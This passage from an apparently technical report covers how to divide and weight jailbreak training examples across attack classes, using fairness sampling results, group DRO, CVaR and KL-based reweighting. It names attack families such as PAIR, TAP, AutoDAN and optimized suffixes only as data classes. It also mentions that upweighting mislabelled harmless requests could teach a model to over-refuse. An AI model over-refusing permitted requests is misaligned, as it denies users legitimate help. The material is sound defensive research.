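Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many attackers switch to the weakest class. The worst-class division leads to fewer successful attacks than the average division once about a third of attackers switch, or about three quarters if the floor is used.

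In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this weakness of minimizing the maximum and propose a compromise, which is to replace each group's data with a blend of that group and the whole population. For attack classes, this amounts to minimizing a weighted sum of the maximum and the average, and the weight on the maximum can be read as the share of attackers expected to switch. With equal weights, the developer buys 232 examples of class 1 and 768 of class 2, and gets attack success rates of 6.6% and 17.2%. Compared with the pure worst-class rule, the rate for class 2 is less than a point higher and the rate for class 1 is almost ten points lower.

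### Evidence from subgroup data

Survey statisticians have studied how to divide a fixed sample among groups since Jerzy Neyman's work on stratified sampling in 1934. In machine learning, most of the evidence comes from research on fairness, where the groups are kinds of people or images and the aim is a classifier that is accurate for every group. These studies test the shape of the learning curves, but they don't measure attack success.

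Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, derived the average rule for groups with equal costs. Under this rule, rare groups should get more than a proportional share of the data. If $b = 0.5$ and two classes are equally hard, a class that makes up 10% of attacks should get about 19% of the examples. Their model also has a term that falls with the total number of examples from all groups. This term doesn't affect the best division when the total is fixed, but it does when the budget is in money and costs differ, because buying cheaper examples then increases the total.

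They tested the model on five datasets by varying each group's share of a fixed-size training set. On a set of animal and vehicle photographs, the average loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data. Across the datasets, the average loss changed little in the middle of the range, even where the losses of individual groups changed considerably, as in the two-class example. Methods that give small groups more weight helped most when a group had very few examples, and less when the data were already well divided.

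When the fitted exponent $b$ is low, a small error in it can ruin a division made by the worst-class rule but hardly affects one made by the average rule. The fitted exponents were close to 0.5 for both groups of photographs, but between 0.02 and 0.21 on the other four datasets, which covered skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes. Suppose again that $a_2$ is twice $a_1$. The worst-class rule gives class 2 four times as many examples as class 1 when $b = 0.5$, 32 times as many when $b = 0.2$ and 1,024 times as many when $b = 0.1$. Under the average rule, the ratio rises only from 1.6 to 1.9 as $b$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

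The exponents also differed between groups within a dataset, but both rules assume that all classes share the same exponent $b$. If each class has its own exponent $b_k$, the next example of class $k$ lowers that class's rate by about $b_k(p_k - \delta_k)/n_k$. The developer can still multiply this by $\pi_k/c_k$ to get each class's return and equalize the returns across classes, but the best proportions now change with the size of the budget.

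For some groups, accuracy doesn't depend on how much of the training data comes from that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text classifiers on sets of fixed size, raising one subgroup's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the training data contained only older patients or none. But on skin lesions, accuracy for images from one source was almost 10% lower when the training data contained no images from that source.

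Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations for these differences: the subgroup was rare in the earlier training data, the model performed badly on it beforehand, or its labels were unbalanced. None reliably predicted which subgroups would benefit. High attack success before training may therefore be poor evidence that more examples of a class will help.

The distance between the pre-trained model's internal representations of the subgroups was a better predictor. Alloula and colleagues prove that if two subgroups overlap almost completely in those representations, retraining only the model's last layer on a different mix cannot change their accuracies much. A developer could make the same comparison between attack classes before collecting a large batch of examples. It would be a screening test at best, since the experiments used classifiers with two subgroups at a time.

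Both allocation rules also assume that a developer can order examples by class. An automated attacker or a team of contractors may instead deliver a mixture. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, work out how to buy from such sources when the aim is an average over known group frequencies. If a purchase contains $n$ examples and a share $r_k$ of them belongs to group $k$, its effective sample size is

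$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_k \pi_k^2/r_k}.$$

The denominator is one when the shares match the target frequencies and larger otherwise. In the paper's example, a planner has 1,000 dollars to estimate average body-mass index in a state where a quarter of adults are physically active. An urban clinic charges one dollar per measurement, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges two dollars, and its patients match the state's share of active adults. The best purchase is 152 urban and 424 rural measurements. This gives an effective sample size of 529, compared with 500 for rural measurements alone and 346 for urban ones alone.

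So cheap, unrepresentative data can be worth buying if the analyst reweights the groups to their true frequencies. Harding and colleagues prove that this plan is optimal for estimating averages. They extend it to training classifiers, where their upper and lower bounds don't match. They assume that examples of a group are alike whichever source they come from. This assumption may fail for jailbreaks if, for example, contractors and a program write different kinds of persuasive paraphrase.

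### Choosing examples during training

A developer who divides the budget among attack classes in advance has to guess which classes are hard. Collecting the examples in rounds, and testing the model after each one, can replace much of the guessing.

Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, construct a case that makes the saving easy to see. Apply it to 16 classes, where one needs 1,600 examples, four need 400 each and eleven need 100 each, but the developer doesn't know which is which. A fixed division that is certain to be enough must give all 16 classes 1,600 examples, or 25,600 in total. With three rounds, the developer can proceed as follows:

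1. Collect 100 examples of every class (1,600 examples). Tests then show that eleven classes need no more.
2. Bring the other five up to 400 each (1,500 more). Four of them are now finished.
3. Bring the last class up to 1,600 (1,200 more).

The total is 4,300 examples, exactly what the classes need. With only two rounds, the developer has to skip a step. For example, raising all five remaining classes straight to 1,600 after the first round brings the total to 9,100.

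Multi-distribution learning is the general theory of how many examples a learner needs to find one model whose error on the worst of $K$ data sources is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. This number depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension $d$, which measures how many different patterns the family of models can fit. The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Division fixed beforehand | Examples chosen during training |
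|---|---|---|
| Some model makes no errors on any source | $dK/\varepsilon$ | $(d+K)/\varepsilon$ |
| Every model makes some errors | $dK/\varepsilon^2$ | $(d+K)/\varepsilon^2$ |

With a fixed division, the number of examples needed includes the full learning term, $d$, once per source. With a flexible division, it includes $d$ about once, plus a smaller term for testing each source. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, proved the result in the lower right cell for finite families of models, with the logarithm of the family's size in place of $d$. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) and Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, extended it to infinite families.

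The algorithm in *On-Demand Sampling* treats training as a game between two players. The first adjusts the model, and the second shifts weight towards the sources where the model does badly. The first player needs one new example per step, drawn from the current weighted mixture of sources. The second needs a test example from each of the $K$ sources, but can reuse the same $K$ examples for $K$ steps, so testing uses about as many examples as training.

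If $d$ is much larger than $K$, the saving in the worst case for the fixed division can approach a factor of $K$, or about six for six attack classes. If all six classes are equally hard and have separate learning curves, an equal split is already right and allocating in rounds saves nothing.

A few rounds may be enough to get most of the saving. When a perfect model exists, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao show that $r$ rounds need roughly $dK^{\Theta(1/r)}/\varepsilon$ examples. Three rounds reduce the factor of $K$ to about $\sqrt{K}$, and about $\log K$ rounds remove it. When no perfect model exists, their algorithm takes about $\sqrt{K}$ rounds. For six classes, both round counts are between two and three, ignoring constants, so a developer could reasonably plan for a few rounds of collection rather than a continuous process.

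A much simpler method is to take each new example from whichever class currently has the highest loss. Abernethy and colleagues show that if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is the lowest point), the gap between the worst class's loss and its lowest possible value shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. This holds up to an extra error that depends on the size of the smallest test set used to compare classes. Language models don't have convex losses, so for them the method is only a heuristic.

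Always choosing the group that looks worst can also go wrong if early test results are misleading by chance. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, found that such a rule often settled on a wrong mixture in simulations. Their method adds a margin for uncertainty to each group's measured loss and draws a minimum number of examples from every group. Each round uses one example for training and one for testing, so half the budget goes to testing. They also prove that for some problems no method can close the gap to the best mixture faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

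On real data, adaptive sampling helped most when there were few examples. In a task that predicts income from census records, it had a sizable lead over equal sampling at first, but both approached 80.5% accuracy in the worst group. That was about the highest accuracy this type of classifier could reach for white men, even when trained only on them.

The census task therefore has a floor, and the adaptive methods kept sampling mainly from the group that had reached it. The same would happen in the two-class example with a floor. After starting with 100 examples of each class, a rule that always picks the worst class would take the other 800 from class 2. Success on class 2 would fall from 30% to 16.7%, while success on class 1 would stay at 10%. Shekhar and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a measure of whether a group's accuracy was still rising. In a simulation with one group at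 its floor, this left the worst group's accuracy about the same and raised the other group's accuracy by four points.

Error floors also increase the number of examples needed for testing. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026), the testing part of the bound is $K(\varepsilon+\eta^*)/\varepsilon^2$, where $\eta^*$ is error caused by label noise. When the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is two percentage points, raising $\eta^*$ from zero to ten points multiplies this part by six. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, proves that a similar term is unavoidable for learners that must return a model from the original family.

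That restriction matters because developers usually deploy one model. The algorithm in *On-Demand Sampling* returns a random mixture of models, and turning it into a single majority vote weakens the guarantee to twice the best achievable worst-case error. If the lowest achievable attack success rate on the worst class were 10%, the majority vote would only be guaranteed to keep it to about 20%. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* reports that a learner needs far more examples when it must return a single model from the family.

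Experiments with neural networks are more encouraging than the guarantees. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao adapted their method to draw its training batches from the groups with high error, and compared it with group DRO, which draws evenly from the groups and changes their weights. With standard settings, their method had higher accuracy in the worst group: 86% against 77% on photographs of birds, 89% against 42% on celebrity faces and 70% against 67% on sentence pairs. When they stopped training early, however, it reached only 43% on the sentence pairs, against 78% for group DRO. These results support drawing more often from weak groups, but all the data came from fixed datasets, so they don't measure how much fresh data a developer would save.

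### Pilot data

To use either rule, a developer must estimate $a_k$, $b$ and the floors from training runs at several sizes. Two sizes are enough for a curve without a floor. If attack success falls from $p$ to $p'$ when the number of examples grows by a factor $m$, then $b = \log(p/p')/\log m$.

The spacing of the sizes matters as much as the number of test requests. Suppose the true exponent is 0.5 and the developer tests each model on 300 requests. If success falls from 10% to 5% over a fourfold increase in examples, the standard error of $b$ is about 0.22, which is too large to be useful. If success falls from 20% to 5% over a sixteenfold increase, the standard error is about 0.10. Neither figure includes variation between training runs, so the developer should also repeat each run with different random samples.

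Estimating a floor requires measuring the success rate with at least three different numbers of examples. If each number is the same multiple of the one before, and the success rate drops first by $D_1$ and then by $D_2$, the floor is the last measured rate minus $D_2^2/(D_1-D_2)$. For class 2 in the example, the success rate is 30% with 100 examples, 20% with 400 and 15% with 1,600. The drops are 10 and 5 points, so the formula gives $15 - 25/5 = 10$, which is the correct floor.

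But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the last measurement. The formula would give a floor of 5% if that measurement were 14%, and about 13% if it were 16%. With 300 requests, the measurement's standard error is two points. Reducing it to half a point takes about 5,100 requests, far more than most jailbreak tests use.

Rolf and colleagues ran a full pilot on book reviews from two genres, aiming to minimize the worse genre's loss. They took 2,500 reviews of each genre and trained on subsets with five different ratios and 14 different sizes, five times each, for at least 350 training runs. They then fitted the curves and used them to divide a new training set. Across ten repetitions, this division gave a lower loss on the worse genre, on average, than an equal split or one that matched the population, without raising the average loss.

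The individual estimates varied widely. For a new set the same size as the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4%. For a set eight times as large, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%, although the best share in hindsight was 7%. Alloula and colleagues also found power-law fits unstable and used straight lines instead. These lines describe how much a group responds within the tested range but give no basis for extrapolating beyond it.

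Hundreds of training runs are practical for the simple classifier that Rolf and colleagues used, but much less so for a language model. A smaller pilot could train on three widely spaced numbers of examples from each class, holding the other classes fixed, and record the cost of every usable example. The developer could then use the fitted curves to plan a batch no more than two or three times the size of the pilot, and refit the curves before buying the next batch. Until the tests are precise enough to distinguish a floor from a slow decline, giving every class a minimum share of the examples limits the damage from a wrong estimate. In the example with the floor, reserving 200 of the 1,000 examples for class 1 would keep its success rate at 7.1% instead of 16.4%, and would raise class 2's by only 0.6 percentage points.

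## Weighting rules from distributionally robust optimization

After collecting the examples, a developer still has to choose how much each one counts in the training loss. The main rules for setting these weights come from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the worst expected loss over a set of possible data distributions. The rules use different sets, and the set determines whether a rule weights whole attack classes or single examples.

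### The group DRO objective and algorithm

Let $L_k(\theta)$ be the mean adversarial loss over the $n_k$ examples of class $k$. Group DRO minimizes the largest of these means:

$$\min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{k=1}^K q_k L_k(\theta),$$

where the $q_k$ are again the class weights. The two forms are equal because a weighted average never exceeds its largest member, and reaches it when that member has all the weight. The number of examples doesn't appear, so a class with 50 examples counts as much as one with 5,000.

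Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave the algorithm that most later work uses. All weights start equal, and each training step does the following:

1. Pick a class $k$ at random, with the same chance for each, and draw one of its examples.
2. Compute the example's loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply $q_k$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
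4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Update the model with the example's gradient multiplied by $q_k$.

The extra work adds less than 5% to training time. Sagawa and colleagues also found that the method needs strong regularization to help networks that can fit every training example.

Repeated multiplication makes a class's weight depend on its accumulated loss, not just its latest one. If three classes had constant losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, and the algorithm measured all three at every step with $\eta = 0.1$, their weights would be 0.17, 0.22 and 0.61 after ten steps, and 0.01, 0.02 and 0.98 after forty. In practice, the extra weight usually lowers the hard class's loss, which slows the shift. But if that loss can't fall any further, the class keeps gaining weight for as long as training continues.

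### A game between the model and the weights

Like the algorithm in *On-Demand Sampling*, group DRO is a game between two players. One chooses the model to minimize $\sum_k q_k L_k$, and the other chooses the weights $q_k$ to maximize it. The game is at equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

A one-parameter model illustrates this. Let the losses of two classes be $\theta^2$ and $4(\theta-1)^2$. With equal weights, the best parameter is $\theta = 0.8$, where the losses are 0.64 and 0.16. The opponent responds by moving weight to class 1. At equilibrium, class 1 has weight 2/3, class 2 has weight 1/3, $\theta$ is 2/3 and both losses are 0.44. The maximum loss has fallen from 0.64 to 0.44, but the unweighted mean has risen from 0.40 to 0.44.

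If we add a third class with loss $(\theta - 0.7)^2$, which is almost zero at $\theta = 2/3$, its equilibrium weight is zero because the opponent gains nothing by putting weight on a class whose loss is below the maximum. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025), which applies group DRO to safety training, states that the optimal solution gives every group the same loss. In general, this is true only of the groups that still have weight, so unequal class losses don't imply that training has failed.

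*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the duality gap to measure distance from equilibrium. The gap is the current model's highest class loss minus the lowest weighted loss that any model could reach under the current weights. For the equal-weight solution above, it is $0.64 - 0.40 = 0.24$. The highest class loss is only 0.20 above its lowest achievable value, and the gap is always at least as large as this excess. Nobody can compute the lowest reachable weighted loss for a language model, so the gap is mainly a tool for proofs.

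The proof by Sagawa and colleagues shows that the expected excess shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. It assumes that the loss is non-negative, bounded and convex in the parameters, that its gradients are bounded, and that the parameters stay within a bounded convex set. Jailbreak training breaks several of these assumptions, since its loss isn't convex and, without a cut-off, isn't bounded. The result applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, while developers normally keep the parameters from the last step.

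Convexity also determines whether fixed weights can produce the group DRO solution. With a convex loss, that solution always minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights, such as 2/3 and 1/3 in the example, but finding them requires solving the game first. With a non-convex loss, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting of the losses has its minimum at one of two other parameter values, where the worst-case loss is 1.0. Setting weights once, for example by inverse class size, is therefore only a heuristic.

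### Drawing classes by weight

Drawing every class equally often wastes computation once the weights become uneven. An example from a class with weight 0.01 takes as long to process as any other, but barely changes the model. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, instead draw class $k$ with probability equal to its weight $q_k$ and use the example's full gradient. On average, this moves the model in the same direction as drawing classes equally and weighting their gradients.

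The weight update then needs a correction, because a class drawn more often would gain weight for that reason alone. Dividing the loss by the class's probability removes the effect:

$$q_k \leftarrow q_k \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\,\ell}{q_k}\right),$$

followed by the same normalization. A class with a probability of 0.1 comes up a tenth as often as one that is certain to be drawn, and each of its losses counts ten times as much.

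This is the EXP3 algorithm for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine played. Here the machines are attack classes and the payout is the model's loss. The algorithm must keep sampling classes that looked easy earlier, because it observes a class's loss only when it draws from that class.

For $K$ classes, the error bound improves from about $K\sqrt{\log K/T}$ with even draws to $\sqrt{K\log K/T}$, which cuts the number of examples needed for a given accuracy by a factor of $K$. Soma and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Zhang, Bai and colleagues reach the same order by drawing one example from every class at each step. With six classes and the constants in the bounds set to one, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 402,000 examples when drawing one at a time evenly across classes, and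 67,000 when drawing one from every class at each step. These are upper bounds for convex problems, so the ratio is more informative than the totals.

Dividing by a small probability can make the weights jump. With $\eta = 0.01$, a loss of 1.5 multiplies a class's weight by 1.015 without this division, but by 4.5 if the loss is divided by a probability of 0.01. Zhang, Bai and colleagues use a variant of EXP3 that adds a small constant to the denominator, which limits these jumps but introduces a slight bias. They also found errors in two earlier proofs. Soma and colleagues overlook that each step's losses depend on earlier draws. The original proof for *On-Demand Sampling* treats reused test examples as fresh, and Haghtalab and colleagues later replaced the reuse with a bandit method.

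Uneven class sizes cause a separate problem. If one class has 50 examples and another has 2,000, drawing equally from both repeats each example in the small class 40 times as often as each example in the large one, which encourages the model to memorize the small class. Zhang, Bai and colleagues propose drawing from every class at each step in proportion to its size, for example one example from the small class and 40 from the large one. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the large class's loss and gradient. Their guarantee for each class then improves with its number of examples, until that number reaches the square of the smallest class's size.

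### Conditional value at risk

Developers sometimes have no class labels, or don't trust the ones they have. They can then weight the examples directly, but they must limit the weights, because otherwise the worst distribution puts everything on the single hardest example. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps each weight. For $N$ examples with losses $\ell_i$ and a chosen fraction $\alpha$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{w}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\ell_i \quad\text{with}\quad 0\le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha N},\quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

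The maximum gives the hardest examples as much weight as the cap allows, so CVaR is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. For losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, CVaR is 0.73 (the plain mean) at $\alpha = 1$, 1.0 at $\alpha = 2/3$ and 1.5 at $\alpha = 1/3$.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this together with an equivalent form:

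$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\tau}\Big\{\tau + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max(\ell_i-\tau,\,0)\Big\}.$$

The best threshold $\tau$ separates the fraction of examples with the highest losses from the rest, and only examples with losses above $\tau$ affect the gradient. A trainer can sort the losses in each batch and average the gradients of the highest ones.

Small batches underestimate CVaR because they often contain none of the hardest examples. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst 1% have a mean loss of 0.995, but the largest loss in a batch of ten averages only 0.91. Levy and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ for batches of size $n$. In their image experiments, it was negligible even with batches of ten. The number of gradient computations their method needs grows as $1/\alpha$, so protecting the worst 1% can take about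 a hundred times as many as minimizing the average.

Soma and colleagues and Zhang, Bai and colleagues also suggest capping class weights when one outlying class would otherwise dominate. With six classes and a maximum weight of one half, training minimizes the mean loss of the two worst classes. If the worst class's loss is already at its floor, that class takes only half the weight and the next-worst class gets the other half.

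### The Kullback–Leibler dual

CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the worst fraction and none to the rest. A smoother rule allows any weights that stay close to equal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\sum_i w_i\log(Nw_i)$. This is zero for equal weights and $\log N$ when one example has all the weight. The set of allowed weights is a divergence ball with radius $\varepsilon$, and training minimizes

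$$\max_w \sum_i w_i\ell_i \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i w_i\log(Nw_i)\le\varepsilon.$$

To solve the inner problem, charge a price $\lambda$ for each unit of divergence and maximize

$$\sum_i w_i\ell_i - \lambda\Big(\sum_i w_i\log(Nw_i)-\varepsilon\Big).$$

At the maximum, moving a little weight from one example to another changes nothing. The derivative $\ell_i - \lambda\log(Nw_i) - \lambda$ must therefore be the same for every example, which gives

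$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\lambda)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\lambda\log(Nw_i) = \ell_i - \lambda\log \mathbb{E}[\exp(\ell/\lambda)]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the plain average over examples. Putting this back into the expression cancels the individual losses and leaves $\lambda\varepsilon + \lambda\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\ell/\lambda)]$. Every price $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the original maximum, and convex duality guarantees that the lowest bound is exact:

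$$\max_{w:\,\mathrm{KL}\le\varepsilon}\sum_i w_i\ell_i = \min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\ell/\lambda)\big]\Big\}.$$

The search over $N$ weights is now a search over one number. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Hong, 2013) shows that the whole training problem reduces to a single convex minimization in this way. WARDEN, a jailbreak training method by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, is built on the same formula.

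The group DRO update comes from the same calculation. Chen, Han and colleagues derive it by choosing, at each step, the class weights that maximize the weighted loss minus a penalty for divergence from the previous weights. The solution multiplies each previous weight by $\exp(\eta L_k)$, so $1/\eta$ replaces $\lambda$.

The table below applies the formula to three classes with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5. Its last column gives the number of steps group DRO would take to reach the same weights if the losses stayed constant and the algorithm measured all three at each step, with $\eta = 0.1$.

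| $\lambda$ | Weight at loss 0.2 | Weight at loss 0.5 | Weight at loss 1.5 | Weighted loss | Radius $\varepsilon$ | Group DRO steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.006 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 1.06 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.48 | 0.98 | 40 |

At $\lambda = 5$ the weights are nearly equal, and the weighted loss is close to the mean of 0.73. At $\lambda = 0.25$ the weighted loss is almost the maximum, 1.5. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) treats these objectives as one family with the parameter $t = 1/\lambda$. Setting $t$ to zero gives the average loss, large positive values approach the maximum, and negative values favour the easiest examples.

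For large $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\ell/\lambda)]$ is approximately the mean loss plus the variance divided by $2\lambda$, so mild reweighting penalizes uneven losses. At $\lambda = 5$ the approximation gives 0.764, and the exact value is 0.765. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) links this term to the cumulant generating function, from which the approximation follows.

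The ball can also be based on the chi-square divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in the weights. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) shows that for radius $\rho$ the worst-case loss is then at most the mean plus a penalty of $\sqrt{\rho}$ standard deviations. The bound is exact as long as reaching it doesn't require negative weights. With $\rho = 0.1$, the three losses get weights of 0.23, 0.29 and 0.48. These weights increase linearly with the loss, so one extreme example has less influence than under the exponential rule.

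Fixing $\lambda$ and fixing $\varepsilon$ lead to different training runs. If training reduces all three losses to a tenth of their size, a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.25 gives weights of 0.26, 0.30 and 0.44, so the emphasis on the hardest example mostly disappears. With a fixed $\varepsilon$, the best $\lambda$ also falls to a tenth and the weights stay at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.98. The effect of a fixed $\lambda$ also depends on how the developer measures the loss. Summing it over a 50-token answer instead of averaging it makes every exponent 50 times as large, enough to turn mild weighting into training on the maximum loss.

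### Weighting by class or by example

Class weighting requires a label on every training example, but no labels when the model is in use. Labels are usually easy to get for jailbreaks because the developer knows which method produced each one. But a class's average can hide a hard subclass, as it can when classes are merged.

A hypothetical data set has two classes of 1,000 examples each, automated search and optimized suffixes. The automated search class contains 900 prompts from PAIR and TAP with a loss of 0.2 each and 100 from AutoDAN with a loss of 3.0 each, so its mean loss is 0.48. Every optimized suffix has a loss of 0.6. Suffixes are therefore the worst class by mean loss, although the hardest examples are all in automated search.

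| Rule | PAIR and TAP | AutoDAN | Suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Exponential weights by class, $\lambda = 1$ | 42% | 5% | 53% |
| All weight on the worst class | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Exponential weights by example, $\lambda = 1$ | 22% | 41% | 37% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of examples | 0% | 100% | 0% |

No setting of the class weights would focus on AutoDAN, because even if automated search had all the weight, nine tenths of it would go to the easy prompts. Weighting by example would focus on AutoDAN without needing a label for it. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is also an upper bound on the mean loss of any class that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, including classes nobody has labelled, so lowering CVaR lowers the bound on all of those losses.

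However, CVaR also covers every other collection of examples of that size, and most of these are meaningless. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa et al., 2019) illustrates this with six sentences, one ungrammatical. Applied to single sentences with a small enough $\alpha$, CVaR makes the model assign the ungrammatical sentence the same probability as each of the other five. In jailbreak data, the highest losses may come from harmless requests mislabelled as harmful, and giving those more weight would teach the model to over-refuse.

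Oren and colleagues instead applied CVaR to topics, which they found by clustering the text. They trained on a mixture of 10% restaurant and business reviews and 90% news, then tested on reviews. Applying CVaR to topics lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. Adding the news to a training set of only reviews had raised perplexity from 32 to 43.

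Their first version put almost all its weight on long news stories, which are hard for any model to predict. They corrected this by subtracting from each topic's loss an estimate of the unavoidable part, taken from a simple model fitted to that topic. For attack classes, the baseline would be the loss of a model trained on one class alone. If class A has a loss of 1.5 and a baseline of 1.4, while class B has a loss of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.1, weighting by raw loss would favour A, but the possible improvement is four times as large for B. This correction accounts for floors more directly than a cap does, if the developer has the resources to estimate the baselines.

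Class labels don't have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize blond hair in photographs without relying on gender. They replaced the gender label with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% with average-loss training. This suggests splitting classes too finely may be safer than merging them, at least while each group has enough examples.

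Groups can also be based on how often the model fails. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort mathematics problems by how often the model finds a correct answer within eight attempts, and update the groups as the model improves. A problem changes group only when its success rate crosses the boundary by a set margin, so random variation is less likely to move it back and forth. The method then applies EXP3-style weights to the groups, using each group's mean loss so that common groups don't dominate. A developer could sort jailbreaks by success rate in the same way. Mislabelled examples would still collect in the hardest group, so someone would have to inspect it.

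### Training loss and attack success

All of these rules respond to training loss, but the developer cares about attack success, and the two can rank classes differently. For example, a model might either refuse or comply, with the loss equal to the negative log probability of refusal. In class A, it refuses every request with probability 0.6. In class B, it refuses nine requests in ten with probability 0.99 and the tenth with probability 0.2. The mean loss is 0.51 for A and 0.17 for B, so group DRO shifts weight to A. But if the model always gives its more probable response, attacks succeed on none of the requests in A and 10% of those in B. If it instead samples from these probabilities, the success rates are 40% and 9%, and the loss ranks the classes correctly.

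Real losses are a looser guide to attack success, because they track one chosen harmful answer and one chosen refusal, while an attack succeeds with any harmful answer. The model update needs a loss with a gradient, but the weight update needs only a number for each class, so a developer could measure attack success on separate requests every few hundred steps and use those rates in place of $\ell$ in step 3. The convergence proof wouldn't cover this version, because the two players would no longer be competing over the same quantity. Noise from small attack tests would also carry over into the weights.

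## Where reweighting fails

Class weights control how training trades off errors on different examples. If a model can fit every example, there is no trade-off to make, and the weights may change the course of training without changing the final model. When the weights do have an effect, they can favour the wrong examples, because mislabelled data and judging errors also produce high losses.

### Why weights can have no effect

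A model interpolates when it fits every training example almost perfectly. Large neural networks often do so because they have more parameters than examples. A least-squares problem with three parameters and two examples can show what happens to the weights.

Let the model predict $\theta\cdot x$ for the inputs $x_1 = (1,0,1)$ and $x_2 = (0,1,1)$, both with target 1. Training minimizes the weighted squared error, so each step of gradient descent is

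$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\sum_{i=1}^{2} q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i - 1)\,x_i .$$

The first step from zero gives $\eta\,(q_1,\, q_2,\, q_1+q_2)$, which depends on the weights. But every step only adds multiples of the two inputs, so $\theta$ always has the form $a x_1 + b x_2 = (a,\, b,\, a+b)$. Fitting both targets requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=1$, and the only solution is $a=b=1/3$. With any positive weights and a small enough step size, $\theta$ therefore converges to $(1/3, 1/3, 2/3)$.

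Any parameter vector $(s, s, 1-s)$ fits the data just as well. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. The table uses $\eta = 0.5$.

| Steps | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | (0.45, 0.05, 0.50) |
| 10 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.41, 0.19, 0.60) |
| 100 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.67) |

If the two examples had the same input but targets of 1 and 0, no model could fit both. The best prediction would then be $q_1$, and the weights would matter however long training lasted.

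A similar result holds for classification with the logistic loss. With labels $y = \pm 1$, an example's margin is $m = y\,\theta\cdot x$ and its loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some $\theta$ gives every example a positive margin. Making such a $\theta$ longer always lowers the loss, so the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given length of $\theta$.

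For a large margin $m$, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives $w e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}$. A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by 4.6, which is 92% of a margin of 5 but less than 1% of a margin of 500. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simpler argument for whole-number weights. Weighting an example by three is the same as including it three times, and extra copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

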